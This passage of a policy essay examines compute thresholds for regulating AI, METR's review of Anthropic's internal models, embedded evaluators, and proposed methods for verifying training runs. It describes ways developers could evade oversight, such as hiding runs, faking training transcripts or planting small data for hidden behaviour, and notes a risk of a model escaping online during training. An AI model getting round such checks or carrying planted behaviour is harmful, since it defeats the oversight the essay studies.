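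When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations "an acceptable starting point". Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. It's unusual for a company to ask for a rule that would cover more of its own models. The efficiency claim also flatters Anthropic, though that isn't a reason to reject the lower threshold.

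The statement also matters for proposed treaties to slow AI down, some of which rely on governments monitoring every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, or already are. At 35% utilisation, about 9,200 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and they would be much easier to hide than 100,000. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and better methods have since made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

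### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argue that regulators should use training compute to select models for notification and testing, then use the test results to decide what precautions a developer must take. They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and shouldn't be the only basis for those precautions. They consider it better than the alternatives for selecting models because it rises with a model's ability, is a single number, is available early and can be verified by outsiders.

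Outsiders' estimates of a closed model's training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of five, so a regulator would need records from the developer or its cloud provider.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) says that performance rises with compute "with occasional surprising leaps". A legislature can therefore use a compute threshold to cover models above roughly the level of performance it chooses. This argument was more convincing when developers put nearly all their training compute into pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on pretraining scale just as companies turned to other ways of improving their models, such as letting them reason for longer. The EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses while it answers.

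A compute threshold can include models that need less oversight or miss models that need more, and the second failure is more serious. GPT-4.5 is above both thresholds but weaker than several reasoning models that took less compute, so overseers would spend some effort on a model that needed it less. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Grok 4, but it is below even the EU's threshold unless its RL took more than twice as much compute as its pretraining. GPT-4, a much weaker model, is above that threshold.

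Supporters of thresholds can reply that models like Kimi mostly do what larger models could do earlier, so examining the leading models gives regulators some warning of what cheaper ones will do a few months later. This defence works only if the leading models are above the threshold. Anthropic's statement suggests that in 2026 some of them weren't, at least under the American rules.

### Hooker's objections

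The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker published the most thorough critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in 2024. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But the parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Falcon took about five times as much compute as Llama by the six-FLOP rule. The example still supports her, but a factor of five matters less for a threshold meant to separate models whose compute differs by a factor of ten or a hundred.

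Better training methods keep widening that factor, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year.

Hooker also points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Regulators have to examine too many models if the number is too low, and the threshold has little practical effect if it's too high. At the time, no deployed model had reached the American figure, so the order addressed risks that lawmakers expected from future models, while existing models were already producing toxic text and leaking private data. Supporters would say that other laws can deal with those harms and that the threshold is for catastrophes. Even so, Hooker makes a fair point that governments should state which risks they have in mind.

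Early rules left loopholes in how to count FLOP. The EU and California have since closed some of them by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. A developer can still stop a training run just below the compute threshold, or train a small model on the output of a large one, and outsiders might not notice.

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that moves automatically to cover a set percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady. But setting it would require knowing the training compute of every model released that year, which companies mostly keep secret. Developers also couldn't tell before a training run whether the model would be in the top few per cent, so regulators would lose the early notice that makes compute an attractive measure.

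Epoch AI's projection could lead a regulator to raise the threshold to avoid having 200 models to examine, while McCandlish's statement could lead it to lower the threshold to avoid missing efficient models. A single threshold can't solve both problems, so most proposals now add a second test.

### Other ways to choose

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal overview, lists benchmark results, revenue, number of users, intended uses and parameter count as alternatives to training compute. Parameter count is the weakest, since it doesn't reflect how much the model was trained.

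A revenue threshold would use a figure that companies already report and auditors check. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei said that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or spending. Exempting companies with low revenue protects small competitors, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that trains very large models and sells nothing. For this reason, California gives frontier developers with less revenue lighter duties rather than exempting them.

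**Research spending** comes closer to what overseers care about, because it includes experiments and models that a company never releases. Judging by their share-offering documents, Anthropic would be far above a threshold of $1 billion a year on research compute, and MiniMax and Z.ai would be far below it. But a dollar threshold goes out of date quickly when a company's compute spending grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI found at Anthropic.

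Capability tests come closest to measuring the risk itself, but they come late in a model's development, and their results can be a poor guide to what people could do with the model. Testing every model on the market would be impractical, so regulators would still need an easy way to decide which to test, and they could use training compute for that.

Anthropic's recommendation combines two of these measures. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that applies only to large developers would cover more of their efficient models without adding many companies, but it would still miss Kimi K2 Thinking. The EU could designate such a model based on its test results if the Commission noticed it and had the staff to act, so the European rule is the better design of those now in force.

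California may move towards regulating companies' total activity. In November 2026 a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes this as a cap on the compute a company can use for AI research done by AI systems. None of these proposals was law when the legislature prepared to return on 7 December.

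Such a cap would address McCandlish's concern that AI-led research could speed up progress without any larger training runs. But the compute it covers would be much harder to measure than that of a single run, because researchers and AI agents share the same chips. When an agent writes the code for an experiment that a person designed, the company could attribute the compute to either one.

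## What reviewers given access inside a company can and cannot establish

Most of the methods described so far need a released model that outsiders can query, download or read a summary about. Developers also train models they never release, which outsiders can detect only as part of a company's total chips and spending. These models may matter more than the public ones because the company's researchers can use them to build the next model.

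Anthropic had at least three such models in the second half of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training ended in July for the one codenamed Model 2, in August to September for Model 3, and in September to October for Model 4.

Anthropic described Model 2 in its August risk report as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and kept it for internal use. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index, or about a month of progress. But it did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers. Zvi guesses that Anthropic hadn't bothered to give it many general skills. If so, even an outsider who knew its index score would have underestimated how useful it was to the company.

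### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The public knows about Models 3 and 4 mainly because Anthropic let METR, the non-profit evaluator, see its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI doing research, and whether anything was likely to stop the speed-up.

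According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic shared, which included:

- past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), and in the use of chips and data;
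- training compute in each of many areas;
- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers;
- headcount, the code staff had written and the money they spent running AI agents;
- staff surveys, forecasts for a future model and about 15 interviews.

Outsiders have to guess at almost everything on this list. Anthropic still withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR had also planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

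METR didn't test the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to them. The reviewers could compare benchmark scores with training records and researchers' accounts, and a company would find it hard to falsify all three consistently. But they couldn't independently confirm that a model had earned the score in Anthropic's records.

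### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team shared this judgement, which was based on benchmarks, internal data and interviews.

The benchmark part is the easiest to follow. The AECI combines results from hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic, on about 300 models, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that puts models and tests on one scale. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a test is:

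expected score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the score rises with ability. Software finds the values that best fit all the known results, so a model can get an index score without taking every test.

Under the formula, a rise from 98% to 99% on a test implies the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 67%. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, a few badly marked questions can therefore shift the estimate a lot. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were approaching that point.

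To measure the change of pace, METR plotted each model's score against its date and fitted two straight lines that met in October 2025. It dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees got access. The second line was 1.9 times as steep as the first (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

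That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 times, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that the company hadn't released. Those models also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. Someone who could see only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had one unusually good release, Mythos, and otherwise carried on as before.

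The ratio fell to 1.4 when the fit included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The two versions of the index are also hard to compare. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear account of how they differ, but guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks while Epoch AI's depends more on maths.

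Since December, outsiders have been able to roughly check the 1.9 using the AECI scores that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published with the company's loss figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025, a rise of about 15 points a year. At that pace Anthropic would have reached about 150 by October 2025. Its internal model of November 2026 scored 186.3, which implies a rise of about 33 points a year from October 2025, just over twice as fast. This check uses three models and the same index, so it supports METR's arithmetic but can't show whether the index measures the right thing.

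### Finding the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute could still have been growing, but not at a faster rate than before. No outsider could have established this, because Epoch AI's range for the training compute of Claude Opus 4 alone spans a factor of four, which is far too wide to show whether growth has sped up. The finding fits Sam McCandlish's later statement that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

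Several other possible causes of the acceleration remain, including more hiring, more compute for experiments, and researchers getting more done with AI. METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace had doubled, an 80% share would mean that Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure.

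The interviews help explain how AI might have had this effect. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tries many more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, someone who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for chips to run it, and many of the extra experiments will lead nowhere.

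METR found that AI was mostly assisting people and couldn't yet make very important contributions to training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view changed several times as it received more detail. Reviewers who depend on a company to explain its own data often have this difficulty, and a longer stay would help.

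### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full report ran to about 100 pages. The material METR couldn't describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

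McCandlish gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

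METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. It wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal given the stakes. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

Readers therefore have good reason to believe that METR saw detailed evidence and that most of its team found it persuasive. They can partly check the benchmark estimate, but they cannot check the views on bottlenecks and have very little information for judging the 80% figure. Another group of experts could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, and nobody outside the company could tell which group was right.

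The reviewers' independence therefore matters more than usual. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded through donations. But METR needs companies to let it in, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Zvi supports an alternative suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena the evidence.

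### Comparing the public and private versions

The clearest benefit of METR's access was being able to compare what Anthropic published with what the company believed. Brinsa reports that the public version of the August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The version METR read gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

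The public sentence wasn't false, but a reader couldn't know how close the estimate was to the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

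Reviewers can also find that a company's argument is weak even if its conclusion is right. METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report in May and decided that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to a staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic had shared the list of survey questions and some results of its internal monitoring for the May review. Readers of the public report couldn't have judged the survey without these.

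### Evaluators who stay

The review was a single project, but Anthropic has since begun a longer arrangement with what it calls embedded evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement in September 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started.

Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The researchers may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

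If the last exclusion covers the number of active parameters, evaluators checking a pretraining run can't use the six-FLOP rule and would have to work out the compute from records of chips and hours. That estimate would be good enough for most purposes, but they would find it harder to judge whether a gain in efficiency came from a new architecture or from better data.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are clearly better than those of the earlier review, in which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. They may make less difference for pretraining, since Anthropic's announcement gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share with the public.

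METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Organisations in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face was in early talks.

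OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. It has run a three-week pilot with two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. They agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have signed a voluntary White House accord pledging to use outside auditors or evaluators.

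Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its examiner, decide which records are off limits and end the arrangement. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. METR had just proposed its own minimum terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of its access.

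### When oversight could act

METR's review took eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished training at least one more model in that time. A review like this can therefore inform later decisions but can't delay a particular model. To delay one, an overseer would have to act at one of four points.

| Point | Information the overseer needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Planned size, tokens and chips; data sources and filters; forecasts from small models; security of the cluster | Developers forecast loss well but abilities poorly |
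| At checkpoints | The loss curve, results of the same tests at each checkpoint, and any change of plan | One checkpoint can mislead, and a base model may not show what RL will bring out |
| Before internal use | The trained model, what staff and agents will be able to do with it, and how the company will monitor them | Outsiders see no launch, so they don't know that the moment has come |
| Before release | The finished model with its safeguards, and the company's own test results | Staff may already have used the model for months |

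Existing rules mostly apply at the last of these points. The EU's duty to notify is an exception because it can begin before training starts, but it doesn't stop the run. California's SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries.

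In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have used them for decades. For a finished model, a developer might argue that the model can't do serious harm, or that its safeguards would stop it. Neither claim can be tested before the training run, so a safety case made at that stage has to rely on forecasts.

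A useful case for a training run would therefore need conditions for stopping. For example, the developer could forecast the results at each checkpoint and agree to pause if the model did much better than expected. An overseer would need the forecast in advance so that the company couldn't adjust it to fit the results. The tests would have to include some post-training, because a base model's score can miss abilities that a short period of RL would bring out. The case would also need to cover risks during the run itself, such as whether a model practising with tools during RL could get out onto the internet.

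Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. That is enough time for evaluators who already know the systems to run a prepared set of tests, but much too little for an investigation like METR's, which needed weeks of explanation from staff just to interpret the data.

### Checking a run without seeing its contents

Reviewers can examine only the runs a company shows them. Researchers have proposed technical methods that would let a company prove what it trained, and that it trained nothing else, without handing over its model or data, but none is in use for frontier training.

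Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* sets out the best-known scheme. Each AI chip would occasionally record a hash of the model parameters held in its memory. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, and nobody can recover the file from it. The developer would keep a transcript of every large run, consisting of the training data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints.

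Inspectors would then read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each one to a point in a declared run. To check that a transcript was genuine, the inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of training and see whether each led from one checkpoint to the next. They could do this in a facility that both sides trusted, and take away only the result. The scheme also needs a register of who owns the chips, or a company could train on ones the inspectors didn't know about.

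The sample can be quite small. If a secret run uses a share f of a company's chips and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability of missing it is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

A training run on 10,000 chips out of a million uses 1% of them. Checking 300 chips would miss the run about 5% of the time, and checking 500 would miss it less than 1% of the time. This assumes that every chip in the run recorded at least one hash and that nobody tampered with the records. The second assumption is harder to guarantee because the company has physical possession of the chips.

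The transcript would also have to be more complete than developers' usual accounts. The K2 Team's official total, for example, leaves out the training it discarded in rollbacks. Under Shavit's scheme, the chips would have recorded hashes during that training too, and the team would have had to explain them. A regulator could then count all the compute in a run instead of estimating it from parameters and tokens.

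A developer might still lie about the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes tests that take less computation than repeating the whole training run. One test relies on the model briefly memorizing text it has just trained on. Its loss on a batch of text is slightly lower at the checkpoint right after it trained on that batch than at other checkpoints. If the developer claims to have used a batch at a certain stage and the loss shows no such dip, the claim is probably false.

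Outsiders look for the same kind of signal in membership inference, but they need comparison models. The inspector can use successive checkpoints instead, and can tell from the transcript when the dip should appear. The developer also has to commit to the order of the data in advance, which makes it harder to invent a transcript that fits a finished model.

In the team's experiments, the tests caught the known ways of faking a transcript. But the models were small, and a developer could still add or leave out a small part of the data without being noticed. That small part may be what matters for copyright. At 100,000 tokens each, the 482,000 works in Anthropic's settlement would come to about 48 billion tokens, or 0.3% of a dataset of 15 trillion. A small amount of text planted to give the model a hidden behaviour could also go unnoticed.

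If an inspector repeats part of a training run on a different type of chip, the result won't match exactly, because the chips add up long lists of numbers in different orders. This causes tiny rounding differences that grow over thousands of steps. The inspector then has to accept a close match, which leaves room for cheating. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh (2024) removed the differences by training at higher precision and recording how some of the numbers were rounded. They reproduced training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

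Cryptography could in principle let reviewers check a training run without repeating any of it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen, a system that does this for training. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 600,000 steps, about the number in Olmo 3's pretraining, would take 17 years, and Olmo 3 is 3,200 times larger than the image model. The method would have to become many thousands of times faster before anyone could use it on frontier models.

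*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways governments could eventually check large-scale training. One uses security features built into chips, and two use separate devices attached to them. Many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. An employee who knows about an undeclared run can report it without any new hardware, so protecting staff is one of the few measures that could help with unreleased models now.
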